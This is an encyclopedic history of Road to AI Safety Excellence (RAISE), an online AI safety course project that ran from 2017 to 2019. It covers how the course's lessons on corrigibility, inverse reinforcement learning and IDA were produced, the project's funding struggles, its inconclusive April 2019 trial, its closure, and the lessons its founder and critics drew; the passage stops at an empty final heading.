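# Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE): an online AI safety course, 2017 to 2019, and the lessons of its closure

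## What RAISE set out to teach and how its lessons were made, 2017 to 2019

Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE) was a project to build an online course that would bring people up to research level in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It was led by Toon Alfrink, a Dutch undergraduate, and grew out of a brainstorm by the Dutch branch of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. The project began in June 2017 as Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia (AASAA), released its first regular lessons in March 2019 and stopped in June 2019.

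### The plan of June 2017

Alfrink made his case in *Announcing AASAA*, a short LessWrong post dated 15 June 2017. He counted about 50 researchers in AI safety and wanted the number to be "drastically higher". He had met plenty of capable people who were ready to change careers but could not find a way into the field. They had to learn each idea from the paper that introduced it, usually alone, with nobody to answer questions. They also had no assurance of a job afterwards, so only people with savings or a high tolerance for risk would try.

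Alfrink called such papers "undistilled". Distillation here means rewriting research papers as clear explanations that newcomers can learn from. One of RAISE's listed inspirations was a 2017 essay on "research debt", the burden that builds up when researchers publish results and nobody explains them well.

Under the plan, volunteers would first distil the field into a massive open online course, "Introduction to AI safety". Alfrink would then use the course to convince universities that they could teach the subject themselves. He reasoned that most academics meet a topic as students, come to like it and stay with it for life, so early exposure should produce researchers, though he said somebody should check this assumption.

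Readers questioned several parts of the plan in the comments under *Announcing AASAA*. One asked for evidence that the field was short of talent. Alfrink replied with a passage from November 2015, which he conceded was old. It described two university research centres that had large new grants but might fail to fill their posts, and funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but saw too few people to do it. The questioner had the impression, from a single conversation, that PhD places were very competitive.

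Neither side had much evidence, but the 2015 passage supported a narrower claim than Alfrink's. According to the passage, the shortage existed because the relevant skills take many years to gain, and some other funders held back because they doubted that the research could make progress at all. An introductory course could shorten the early part of the training, but it could do little about the funders' doubts. If PhD places were already oversubscribed, it might mainly add more applicants.

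Another commenter agreed that research debt was a huge problem but doubted the remedy. The best explanations this commenter knew came from researchers who explained things part-time, so perhaps the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, should make its staff spend half their time writing explanations. Others replied that universities already work this way and end up with some teachers who hate teaching, and that people who excel at research seldom excel at explaining. The commenters assumed a choice between working researchers and skilled explainers, but RAISE started with neither. Alfrink wrote in his *RAISE post-mortem* of November 2019 that he had begun with 10 to 15 spare hours a week and without much technical understanding of AI safety.

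The university phase lost priority early. Alfrink admitted in the comments that it was "still a bit vague", since he did not know how new fields become fashionable in academia. By early 2018 the team had decided to aim first at people who already shared its philosophical outlook, and to approach academics later, if at all. When a reader asked that spring why RAISE did not simply help computer science PhD students move into safety research, a team member replied with several complaints about universities, based on personal intuition. The team member said that degrees have a fixed length whatever the subject, that academics have no time to write good explanations, and that getting from high school to useful research takes at least five years when it could take two. They also guessed that Dutch students work about 15 hours a week, when the stakes called for 60 or more. RAISE, which nine months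 earlier had hoped to win universities over, now planned to work around them and described its ultimate goal as a campus of its own.

LessWrong's *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, the wiki page where the team kept its plans, describes what it hoped to build by following an imaginary student in 2020. The student reads a popular essay on superintelligence by the blogger Tim Urban and follows a link at the end to Arbital, a site for explaining mathematics, where a series of articles covers probability, game theory and computability. The student then takes the course itself, which covers technical subjects such as corrigibility and broader ones such as preventing arms races over AI. Software grades most of the assignments, but a few pose open problems. One planned exercise would show students the flaws in existing theories of rational choice and give them at least ten minutes to think of a better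 one. A recruiter reads the answers and picks out the most promising people, and everyone who finishes gets a certificate to hang on the wall. Some of this depended on people outside the project, since Urban would have had to add the link and some organisation would have had to want the recruits.

### From papers to lessons

RAISE tried out its method on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down without resistance. The team found nine papers on or near the subject. One of them, *The Off-Switch Game* by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is an example of what the volunteers had to explain. A robot is considering an action but does not know how much its owner would value it. If the value is equally likely to be +10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and lets the owner decide, the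 owner allows the action when it is worth +10 and hits the switch when it is worth −6, so waiting is worth 5 on average. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, provided that the owner chooses sensibly. The first RAISE lesson covered this paper, and a reader who tried it called it a decent introduction.

Volunteers had trouble mastering such material alone, so the team formed a weekly study group whose work would also produce a course. Members summarized the papers and turned the summaries into mind maps, which are diagrams of how ideas connect. They then used the maps to decide on a set of videos and drafted a script for each. The lecturer, Robert Miles, already made YouTube videos about AI safety. About once a week, he was to go over a draft with a content developer, who was responsible for the quality of the material, and rework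 it to his liking. He filmed at a lightboard, a transparent board that lets a lecturer write while looking into the camera. Alfrink went to London to help build it.

The videos then went back to the study group, whose members wrote exercises for each three-to-six-minute piece of lecture and tried to solve one another's. The team kept a selection of the exercises and put them online with the videos on Grasple, a platform for teaching statistics, which RAISE could use for free.

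An early draft followed the structure of the original papers. The team later chose to break the ideas down and explain them afresh, because it believed a good explanation adds shortcuts that the paper lacks. This was a reasonable view of teaching, and it meant that every lesson required a small amount of original research.

By early 2018 the group had produced 9 summaries, 4 mind maps, 12 lecture scripts, 4 recorded presentations of papers and one prototype lesson. RAISE calculated that a lesson took roughly three months, with each volunteer giving about 4 hours a week. The team thought this figure somewhat misleading, because it had also done about 60% of the work for another six or seven lessons. Even so, it expected to need six more months for corrigibility and over five years for all of AI safety. It wanted to finish each subject in three months at most and the full course in two years.

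Staffing seems to have been part of the trouble. According to the staffing list on the LessWrong project page, last updated on 31 January 2018, the study group had thirteen members and required four hours a week and no technical understanding. Five people carried full responsibility for the project, a role that required only a "superficial" grasp of the subject. The content developer position, the only one that required near-complete understanding, was vacant.

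Turnover made matters worse. More than 80 people signed up to volunteer over the life of the project, Alfrink recalled in his *RAISE post-mortem*, but most never showed up consistently. Without contracts, the team could not predict how many would attend in a given month. It spent much of its time introducing newcomers to the work and struggled to judge the quality of what they wrote. The team gradually began paying people, and about a year in it set up a small content team at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England. The hotel gave free or cheap room and board to people working on effective altruism projects (attempts to do the most good with a given amount of time or money).

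In a separate appeal, RAISE had looked for outside experts in each broad branch of the field who could propose a structure for part of the course and name the papers each section should draw on. Course designers normally make these decisions before anyone writes a lesson, but RAISE's pilot lesson was already online when it made the appeal.

Alfrink had expected much less work. The project page described the job to prospective volunteers as not hard, since a single university lecturer often puts a course together in a few weeks. In the comments on the *RAISE post-mortem*, he wrote that as a student assistant he had watched a professor plan an entire course the day before it started. He added that the professor already had a syllabus and a well-understood topic.

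### The prerequisites track

While work on the corrigibility scripts progressed slowly, RAISE took on a second course that was nearly complete. Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had written a guided path through mathematics textbooks in 2015 and then abandoned it. RAISE met them in the spring of 2018 and agreed to publish and extend their work, starting on 4 May. The aim was to get 80% of the useful concepts in a bachelor's degree from 20% of the material.

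Each level listed a few big ideas and what a student should be able to do before moving on, explained why the topic mattered, and pointed to textbook chapters and exercises. A student who already knew the topic could skip to the closing challenges. The team had promised a level every week. In the post releasing the first level, *Fundamentals of Formalisation level 1*, it cut the pace to one every two weeks and warned that the challenges were still incomplete.

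Level 1 covered truth tables, the logic of "all" and "some", and methods of proof. The team later revised the course and added lessons. In the revised track, the logic of "all" and "some" and the introduction to proofs have a lesson of their own. The online version also gained solutions to the exercises, and the team told students they could skip the extra problems it had written.

The complete path had 20 levels, two of them optional. After logic and basic set theory, it covered Turing machines, an idealised model of a computer, and the halting problem: no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Later levels covered proof by induction, recursive functions and model theory, which connects formal statements to the structures they describe. Level 20 ended with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The first shows that any consistent formal system that can handle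 ordinary arithmetic, and whose rules a computer could check, contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The stated reason for teaching this was that an AI that reasons by formal proof would run into the same limits, so its designers would need to get round them or show that they do not matter.

That reason appeals mostly to people in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning and decision-making associated with MIRI. RAISE had advertised the track more broadly, telling students that by the end they should be ready to understand most work in AI safety. A reader immediately asked whether "most work" included that of OpenAI and DeepMind, since the track contained no machine learning. Istre answered that he had trained only in the foundations of mathematics, so MIRI's approach was the natural place to start, and that he was working to fill the gap. In 2019 another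 reader noted that the topics matched the first two years of an ordinary computer science degree and doubted that they would get anyone as far as MIRI's research problems.

RAISE confirmed the readers' view of the scope when it published the full curriculum in July 2019, after the project had ended. It said the material was useful for agent foundations but not for machine learning, and that the planned extensions had never happened. By then 13 of the 20 levels were online. Philip Blagoveschensky, Davide Zagami, Hoagy Cunningham, Danilo Naiff, Lewis Hammond and Alfrink had built them from Istre and Fowler's text. Students needed an account to see any lessons, and a commenter on *Fundamentals of Formalisation level 2* suspected that many more would register if they could sample the content first.

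### The main track

On 26 February 2019 RAISE announced that regular lessons on safety research itself would begin the following Monday. It called them a minimum viable product, the simplest version worth showing to users, and invited students to join a testing panel and say where they got confused. The lessons covered two topics other than corrigibility, the subject of the prototype. RAISE advised students to set aside a full day each week for each topic.

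One was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano. According to *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, it is meant for tasks that people broadly know how to approach but that are too hard for them to demonstrate or grade. In the amplification step, a person answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI model. In the distillation step (RAISE used "distillation" in a different sense), the developers train a new model to give the same answers quickly by itself. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. RAISE released its 14-part series on IDA in batches on four Thursdays in March. It adapted most of the text from Christiano's existing LessWrong posts with his permission, according to *IDA 5-8/14*.

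The team itself distilled papers into lessons on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system a reward, a number that scores each situation, and trains it to collect as much reward as possible. IRL instead observes how an agent behaves and infers what reward it is trying to collect. RAISE published eight lessons between 4 March and 22 April. The first was titled "the problem of degeneracy", after the difficulty at the root of the subject.

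For example, suppose someone in a two-room flat starts at a desk, walks to the kitchen and stays there. Each room gives a fixed reward per minute, and each minute counts for 90% as much as the one before. The first minute counts as 1, the next as 0.9, the next as 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10 over an endless stay. What rewards would make walking to the kitchen the best choice?

| Reward at the desk | Reward in the kitchen | Total for walking to the kitchen | Total for staying at the desk |
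|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Walking is better in the first three rows. In the last row it ties with every other way of spending the day, because the total is always zero. A reward of zero everywhere therefore makes any behaviour optimal, so an IRL method that only looks for some reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal can return zero every time and be formally correct.

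*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the fact that many reward functions fit the same behaviour as a key challenge of the field. Some differences between these functions are harmless. For example, multiplying every reward by five does not change what the person would choose. Other differences could mislead a robot meant to help. Someone who walks from the desk to the kitchen may hate the desk, in which case any other room will do, or may love the kitchen, in which case only the kitchen will. Watching that one walk is not enough to tell which is true.

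Most of the remaining lessons covered ways to address this problem. In an early one, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the whole set of rewards that make a given behaviour optimal, then looked for a sensible way to choose among them. They preferred a reward under which the observed action beats the next-best action by the widest margin. With the first row's reward, leaving the desk now is worth 9 and leaving a minute later is worth 8.1, a margin of 0.9. With zero reward the margin is 0, so the method prefers the first row's reward. Because larger rewards give larger margins, the method has to cap their size.

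RAISE's second lesson covered "multiple experimentation", or watching the same agent in different surroundings. If the kitchen is closed off and a balcony is added, the agent's choice between desk and balcony gives new information. The third lesson, *IRL 3/8* (RAISE, 2019), covered feature matching. The learner describes each situation by a few measurable features, such as minutes spent in the kitchen, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Any behaviour with the same feature totals as the person's must then earn the same reward, whatever the weights are, so a robot that matches those totals does as well as the person. This avoids the degeneracy, but the robot doesn't learn which weights are right, so the person's goal remains unknown.

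Lesson 4 introduced Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to each of a range of candidate rewards, and maximum entropy methods, which match the observed features while assuming as little else as possible. Lesson 5 extended the maximum entropy methods. According to *IRL 5/8*, RAISE released it three days late, on 4 April, to avoid interfering with a randomised trial. Lessons 6 and 7 covered methods in which the learner asks questions and the human actively teaches. The last lesson covered a technique that trains a system to imitate an expert without first working out the expert's reward.

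A student would have needed about twelve full days to take both series. In March 2019 one of RAISE's full-time content developers told a reader that the lessons should give students an understanding almost as good as reading the papers would, in less time than it would take to find the papers and work through them alone. The developer wrote that early figures suggested the lessons were faster, but that the team was still testing how much students learned.

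## Funding, the April 2019 trial and the closure

RAISE made its lessons on very little money. It first asked the public for funding in early 2018, when it had only one pilot lesson. The team wanted $30,000 for the coming year and hoped for another $30,000. It planned to spend most of this on part-time contracts to reduce turnover.

| | First $30,000 | Second $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Content developer | Two days a week | One more day |
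| Software developer | One day a week | One more day |
| Management | Pay for one member of the team | Enough for three days a week in all |
| Robert Miles | Payment for lectures | – |
| Animator or editor | – | One day a week |
| Other costs | $2,400 | $1,200 |

Both targets together would have paid for 1.8 full-time posts. After other costs, this left at most about $31,000 per full-time year, and Miles's fee had to come out of the same money. RAISE said it could use far more and did not expect diminishing returns until well beyond $200,000.

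One reader promised a donation and another had already sent one. But a LessWrong moderator moved the appeal off the front page under a rule against announcements by organisations. When a reader objected that this would make it harder to start anything new, the moderator answered that newcomers distrust a site if the first thing they see is a request for money. The moderator also thought that most people who knew enough to be interested would see the appeal anyway.

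The funding RAISE received, some of it from a couple of prominent AI safety organisations, paid for about one full-time worker at a fairly low wage. Alfrink recalled that RAISE never had enough money to keep going for more than two months. The team had estimated early on that a lesson took about three months to make, so RAISE could not promise anyone pay for the time needed to finish one.

Alfrink spent nearly all his time on overhead while others wrote the content, much of which he had no time to review. In June 2019 the team acknowledged that the pressure might have been healthy, since it forced RAISE to show results quickly. It had also led to sacrifices the team did not want to make.

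### The EA Hotel

The EA Hotel eased the shortage by making workers cheaper. Its founder, Greg Colbourn, had made some successful cryptocurrency investments and bought the building in Blackpool for about £132,000, including fees. The seaside resort had lost much of its trade when foreign holidays became cheap, and many of its hotels stood empty because they lacked permission to become homes.

RAISE sought recruits for its content team in a LessWrong post on 9 July 2018, *RAISE is looking for full-time content developers*. A commenter looked forward to hearing how the hotel turned out.

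By the end of March 2019, the hotel had spent about £66,500 on some 4,000 person-days of accommodation, or roughly £17 per person per day, not counting the purchase of the building. At this rate, housing and feeding a team of four cost about £24,000 a year, close to the $30,000 that RAISE had once hoped to spend on a few part-time contracts.

The team grew from about one full-time equivalent to about four, and production sped up sharply. By the EA Hotel's own account, RAISE created nearly all of its online course there. Colbourn (2019) described the team's roles in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 2*. Davide Zagami, who had a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and was teaching himself AI safety, led the content work. Hoagy Cunningham, a recent graduate in politics, philosophy and economics, moved Paul Christiano's series on iterated distillation and amplification onto the teaching platform and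 added exercises.

Alfrink took a second job as the hotel's part-time manager. He surveyed its residents and drafted the fundraising post in which Colbourn described them. He was now helping to raise money for two organisations.

Basing itself at the hotel made RAISE cheaper to run, but the hotel was nearly as short of money as RAISE. In February 2019 the hotel had enough money left for three months. Its costs were about £8,000 a month, and rent from guests covered roughly a quarter of that. Colbourn warned that without new donations the hotel would have to start charging the residents it supported or ask them to leave. When RAISE announced its regular lessons later that month, it named the hotel as a sponsor and suggested that readers who liked the work donate to the hotel.

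### The trial of April 2019

RAISE had planned to improve the lessons by guiding a panel of students through them and interviewing each student in depth. In April 2019 it also tested whether the course worked, after a funder gave it one month to do so. This was presumably the randomised trial for which it had held back a lesson at the start of April.

The trial found no benefit. In June the team blamed the design, saying that the trial had few participants and that the wide variation in their scores could have hidden any pattern. It also said it should have tested participants' knowledge before the course as well as after it, though it doubted the deadline had left time for this.

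RAISE's teaching software was also too immature to show how students moved through the course in ordinary use, and the team admitted that it largely did not know how much anyone used the lessons. It wrote that finding this out should be its first priority if it continued the course.

RAISE did not name the funder or publish the number of trial participants, the lessons they studied, the test questions or the scores. A small trial of this kind could prove little.

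Suppose 20 people take part. Half of them study the lessons, and all 20 then take a test marked out of 100. The scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a measure of how widely they spread around the average. Suppose also that the lessons really add 10 points to a student's score. That is half a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

In groups this small, a few strong students who end up in the same group by chance can outweigh the benefit. The gap between the two averages has to reach about 19 points, almost twice the real effect, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the trial would detect the benefit less than one time in five. About one time in eight, the students who took the lessons would score lower on average than those who didn't.

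Testing students beforehand helps because it shows which of them were already strong. If these scores correlate at 0.7 with the final scores, they account for about half of the variation in the final scores (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so the trial needs about half as many people.

| People in each group | Test beforehand? | Chance of detecting the 10-point benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 18% |
| 10 | Yes | 31% |
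| 33 | Yes | 80% |
| 64 | No | 80% |

RAISE most regretted the lack of a first test, but even with one, a trial of this size would have failed to detect a medium-sized benefit about two times in three. The team mainly needed more students, and a month was a short time to find them.

If the lessons had produced a benefit as large as 30 points, even the trial of 20 people would have detected it nearly nine times in ten. So if RAISE's groups were about this small, the result is some evidence against a very large benefit but almost none against a moderate one.

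The meaning of the scores also depends on what the comparison group did, which RAISE did not say. Equal scores would have been worrying if that group had studied nothing. If it had spent April reading the original papers, equal scores would have been good news provided that RAISE's students had finished sooner, because RAISE had described its lessons as a faster route than the papers.

### The refusals

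Before the launch, Alfrink had thought that the best way to win funding was to finish the course and rely on its quality to attract funders. This made the two refusals that came after the launch harder to dismiss. A major AI safety research organisation, which asked Alfrink not to name it, declined to continue its experimental funding. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, turned down an application.

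The LTFF's refusal mattered particularly to the team because the fund did not seem short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, *April 2019* (2019), lists 21 grants totaling $875,150. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 had led the fund to reopen applications for two weeks. Alfrink did not say whether the fund refused RAISE in this round.

One of the 21 grants went to RAISE's lecturer, Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. In the previous round he had asked for money specifically to make videos with RAISE. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the new grant, was sceptical of the product RAISE was developing and thought Miles would do better to make his own videos and help other organisations. He left Miles free to keep working with RAISE if Miles thought that best. The fund paid out this round on 21 March, so Habryka's doubts were probably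 not based on the April trial.

The Long-Term Future Fund paid for other kinds of training. It gave $25,000 to AI Safety Camp, whose application made much the same case as Alfrink's first announcement. At the camp, small teams worked on real research questions with advice from people in the field. The fund also gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a PhD student who had taught himself from mathematics textbooks and reviewed them on LessWrong. Habryka admired Turner for starting on open problems long before he had covered all the recommended background. Students on RAISE's prerequisites track, by contrast, were to work through up to 20 levels of mathematics first.

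The LTFF received almost 100 applications that spring, and Habryka explained that it sometimes turned down a good plan because nobody had time to assess the applicant. A refusal alone was therefore weak evidence of a project's quality, so Alfrink asked what version of RAISE the funders would support. The answer was, roughly, that they strongly agreed with the vision, but that the core product was not coming together well enough to justify further work.

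### The consulting plan

Alfrink and his team concluded from this conversation that they had been wrong to think funders wanted concrete results. On 3 June 2019 RAISE announced that it would move from making a course to consulting on AI safety education.

The team had counted 30 organisations, large and small, involved in AI safety, and not all of them knew of one another. It argued that effective altruism lacked a "management layer" to divide the work and tell people which roles to fill. RAISE would advise grantmakers, students and founders of new projects, help research organisations recruit, and publish its thinking. It would interview researchers and their employers to learn what the field needed. The team wanted one or two more people for this and could offer them free accommodation at the EA Hotel but no salary.

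Habryka replied that he was very likely the funder in question and that the plan did not represent his views well. He had advised the team to work out for itself what needs to happen for AI to go well. The team now proposed to tell other people what needed to happen, which he called "almost the exact opposite". One of his main worries about the course had been that RAISE told people what to learn before it understood the problems itself, and he thought consulting might make this worse.

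He also passed on another LessWrong user's warning that projects to coordinate other people take as much specialist knowledge as technical work, and that each failed attempt to rally people makes the next one harder.

A commenter also questioned Habryka's advice, doubting that anyone knew what needed to happen, even people who had thought about it for years. Habryka answered that he mostly meant the team should think about the question more, including by learning the best existing answers from others. He suspected that RAISE was trying to look as if it was working on the problem. The commenter replied that such a team could just as easily pretend to be thinking hard, since nothing in the short term would show whether its ideas were any good, and that it might be safer to suggest some short, concrete projects. The objection was fair, because lessons at least gave outsiders something to judge.

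Another reader thought the team should have collected more criticism before publishing the plan, and copied the text into a shared document to add comments. RAISE added a note to the announcement saying it had received sizable criticism and was working on a revision, but it never carried out the plan. On 17 July, when RAISE published the curriculum of its prerequisites track, it said it had discontinued all its projects "after reflecting on recent criticism".

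### Why RAISE closed

Two people close to the project explained the closure differently. Chris Leong wrote in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?* (September 2019) that RAISE shut down because its attempt at a study showed no significant improvement. Leong had also lived at the EA Hotel, so he may have heard this from the team.

Alfrink's account, written two months later, does not mention the trial. He wrote that he had run out of funding, now thought RAISE was less important than he had believed, and was "quite tired". The two refusals had weighed on him, as had an insider's comment that AI safety already had a lot of low-quality research and needed better work more than additional work. The funders had tentatively offered him a personal grant to step back and think about what the field needed, which fits Habryka's version of the advice. Alfrink declined it for career reasons.

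Alfrink's version is better supported, since he made the decision and the team had already dismissed the trial as badly designed. Leong may still have been partly right. A funder had set the deadline for the trial, and if it was the one that later withdrew its support, a poor result could have cost RAISE the money. Alfrink did not say whether they were the same funder.

Both accounts leave out the consulting plan. The team was still looking for new members on 3 June, weeks after the trial and after the LTFF had refused funding. The plan then met a hostile reception, and in its July notice RAISE attributed the closure to criticism. The funding refusals had left RAISE without money for a course, and the reaction in June ended its only other proposal.

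Alfrink had already arranged to leave his job at the hotel at the end of June. By November he was working as a software developer at a Dutch state-owned bank, and he planned to turn RAISE's Facebook group into a place to discuss how people enter AI safety.

The course stayed online. The July post set out all 20 levels of the prerequisites track in nearly plain text, so people could read them without an account. The set theory and computability parts still relied on two textbooks that students had to buy. The lessons on inverse reinforcement learning and on iterated distillation and amplification had no such written curriculum and remained on Grasple. Alfrink invited anyone to reuse the material or continue production.

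## What Alfrink and his critics concluded

Alfrink's postmortem of November 2019 ended with six lessons, which he addressed to his former self, warning that other people's experience might differ. In September, Leong had asked on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, why people had doubted RAISE, and critics had answered by the time the postmortem appeared. Alfrink and several critics agreed that the team had lacked expertise, but the critics disagreed about whether even a better-qualified team should have built such a course.

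### Why it had seemed a good idea

Alfrink wrote that when he announced RAISE, he knew perhaps 20 people from the LessWrong community in the Netherlands and had neither a dedicated co-founder nor connections to funders. Looking back, he called the project "downright quixotic". A commenter asked why it had seemed a good idea at the time.

Alfrink gave three reasons. He had been naive about the work involved. He had visited Berkeley around that time, where people were passing on a new prediction that the singularity, when AI overtakes people and transforms the world, was only 15 years away, and he felt he had no choice but to try something. Finally, the project was supposed to be simple and limited, and each step in expanding it had felt logical. He added that he was not very good at knowing his true motivations.

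The team's early 2018 fundraising appeal supports the first reason. In *Raising funds to establish a new AI safety charity*, the team wrote that its work "isn't hard" and carried "little risk". But it also estimated there that the full course was more than five years away at the current pace, so it already had a figure that contradicted its optimism.

The third reason fits less well, because RAISE had never been small. In *Announcing AASAA*, Alfrink already proposed to explain the whole field in one course and then persuade universities to teach it. RAISE did grow, and by early 2018 the team was also considering an online hub for study groups and an agency to measure people's talent for research.

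### The six lessons

Alfrink's first lesson was not to rely on volunteers, though he said this depends on the task and the incentives. Most of RAISE's volunteers never turned up consistently, and production sped up once a team moved into the EA Hotel. But the hotel team also had far more time. On paper, thirteen study group members at four hours a week gave RAISE 52 hours, while four full-time people provide about 160. The volunteers had produced plenty of summaries and draft scripts, and the 2018 appeal called their work mostly a success. But they had trouble turning the drafts into finished lessons, which took sustained attention from somebody who understood the subject.

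The second lesson was to start with capital, by which Alfrink meant a network, knowledge of the field, experience running things, some savings and proof of ability. The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 grants show how much a network could matter. Alex Zhu, one of the fund's managers, recommended $30,000 for each of three independent researchers, partly because Zhu learned a lot about AI safety in every conversation with them. One of the researchers had co-founded a company with Zhu.

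Unknown applicants could also succeed. The fund recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give books to mathematics olympiad medalists, although Habryka did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of the team. Habryka was comfortable with the grant because the team was working with groups that had done similar projects and little could go wrong.

RAISE gained a network as it went along. In the postmortem, Alfrink thanked 20 people, including several AI safety researchers, for outsized contributions. He had less chance to gain expertise because overhead took up nearly all his time.

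Third, Alfrink advised founders to plan their funding before they started. In his view, a project that scrambles for money from month to month has not solved its funding problem, even if it never goes broke. RAISE's two-month runway illustrates this, but he did not say what plan would have worked. In early 2018, the team had asked for a full year's funding.

Alfrink's advice to arrive with proof of ability also seems to conflict with the team's conclusion in June 2019 that it had been wrong to think it needed concrete results. Both could be right if funders mainly want evidence of good judgement. Habryka justified the grant to Alex Turner in roughly this way, endorsing how Turner went about research while doubting the direction of that research.

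The fourth lesson was to consult insiders. A relatively successful researcher had told Alfrink that an hour spent influencing a newcomer's next hundred hours is probably worthwhile if it doubles their impact. That would add the equivalent of 100 hours of the newcomer's work, so even if only one conversation in ten had this effect, each hour of the researcher's time would gain 10 newcomer hours on average. Alfrink warned that insiders would feel like an out-group to founders, and advised founders to put this bias aside.

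In *Looking for AI Safety Experts to Provide High Level Guidance for RAISE*, the team called experts' time "critically scarce" and promised to ask only for high-level guidance. But at least one reader proposed a video call and offered what might be "a lot of content", and researchers readily gave helpful advice when the team asked them about topics. The team showed the prerequisites track to leading figures in the field, and their reaction was "uniformly positive", according to *Soon a weekly AI safety prerequisites module on LessWrong*.

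RAISE consulted insiders, but mostly about what to put in the course, and seems to have asked only much later whether the field needed one. After the Long-Term Future Fund turned RAISE down, one of the fund's grantmakers told the team that improving the route into the field was important but hard. The team wrote in *Our plan for 2019 2020 consulting for AI safety education* that the grantmaker thought an online course, being the first idea that sounded good, would be "a lucky shot if it worked".

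Founders could easily miss such doubts. Habryka observed in the fund's April report that funders in effective altruism tend to give little feedback, even to organisations they turn down. Busy researchers can also make friendly comments on a draft with very little effort. RAISE misread the frank advice it did get, as Habryka's reaction to the consulting plan showed. Founders therefore need to check their understanding of insiders' advice as well as ask for it.

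Alfrink's fifth lesson, addressed to his former self, was that he was working on RAISE not only for impact but also because he needed to be personally relevant. He thought everyone had this need to some extent, and that organising meetups would have satisfied his with much less effort.

Nobody else can test this account of his motives, and a wish that everyone shares cannot explain why RAISE failed. Ben Hoffman, whose comment Habryka had quoted to the team in June, offered a more practical version, warning that starting a project other people will recognise may do harm unless it meets a specific need that the founder is tracking. RAISE could have applied this check by tracking how much students used its lessons.

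### A career's best years

Alfrink's sixth lesson was a hypothesis that he said still needed checking against data. He guessed that the best years of a person's career have 100 times the impact of an ordinary year and that his own would not come until his forties. If so, he might do better to spend his twenties preparing.

Alfrink first wrote that the best years would have 100 times the impact of the average year. A commenter pointed out that this is impossible, because the best years raise the average. If all the impact of a 50-year career were split evenly between two years, each would have only 25 times the average impact. Even if a single year held all the impact, it would have only 50 times the average.

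The median, the middle value when the years are ranked, has no such limit. If the other 48 years each count as 1, the median is 1 and the best years are each 100 times the median.

| A 50-year career | Average year | Median year | Best two years compared with the average | Best two years compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years at 100, the rest at 0 | 4 | 0 | 25 times | No finite number |
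| Two years at 100, the rest at 1 | 4.96 | 1 | About 20 times | 100 times |
| A steady rise from 20 to 100 | 60 | 60 | About 1.7 times | About 1.7 times |

Alfrink changed "average" to "median" and said the 100 was a figure of speech. Another commenter thought the true ratio could easily be infinite, since most people may have no positive impact in more than half their working years.

The last row of the table uses a much lower estimate. According to *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of careers advice from 80,000 Hours, output increases two- to fivefold as people advance along a career path, and moving to an entirely new path can add more.

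Alfrink could justify preparing with far less than a hundredfold difference. If he had 40 working years left and spent 10 of them preparing, with no impact, he would break even if each of the other 30 became a third more valuable. But people also improve by doing the work, so the gain from preparing has to exceed what they would have learned anyway.

Alfrink planned to spend 5 to 10 years building capital and a better model of what needed doing before a possible new venture. A commenter warned him not to overcorrect, because motivation is hard to maintain for that long. The plan was also in tension with his reason for starting RAISE, the Berkeley prediction of a singularity in about 2032. Alfrink now thought he had been too impressed by "the fad of the day". But if the prediction was right, his best years might come too late to matter, since a person in their twenties in 2019 reaches 40 in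 the 2030s.

### Objections to the team

Habryka wrote the reply with the most votes in Leong's thread. He said that the people involved seemed to have no experience of research in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and that they lacked the technical background they were trying to teach. He thought this led them to focus on the obvious things to teach and miss the useful ones.

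This criticism fits the prerequisites track best, although Istre did know the mathematics he was teaching. A commenter on the 2018 announcement had already written that the hard part of safety research was working out the right question to ask, that there were no good resources for learning to do this, and that RAISE seemed to be teaching background knowledge instead. Istre compared learning agent foundations to being handed a map of a mountain range and told to reach the top, and he wanted to mark the easiest trails.

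Habryka's objection has less force against the lessons on iterated distillation and amplification, since most of their text came from Christiano himself.

Habryka also said that he had a broadly positive impression of Alfrink, that the project had promise, and that few people had the skills to carry it out. The last point broadens his objection, because it means another team would have been hard to find. Alfrink had counted only about 50 researchers in the field in 2017, and anyone with the skills to write a good course could probably have done research instead, so a new team would have taken time away from research.

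Larks, another commenter, had kept notes from the time, which suggested that the team was inexperienced for such a difficult project and that its roadmap was "poorly calibrated". The timetable for the prerequisites track supports this. The team promised one level a week from 4 May 2018, which would have put all 20 online by mid-September. It later slowed the schedule to one every two weeks, which would have finished the track in late January 2019, but only 13 levels were online by July 2019.

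The team's later estimates were better. In February 2019 RAISE expected to release the series on inverse reinforcement learning in about ten weeks and the one on iterated distillation and amplification in four. The first took seven weeks and the second took four. Larks was right about the early roadmap, but a full-time team that already had most of its material could predict its pace over a month or two.

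Nobody in the thread replied to Habryka or Larks. Alfrink's second lesson, two months later, largely conceded their point about experience.

### Objections to any such course

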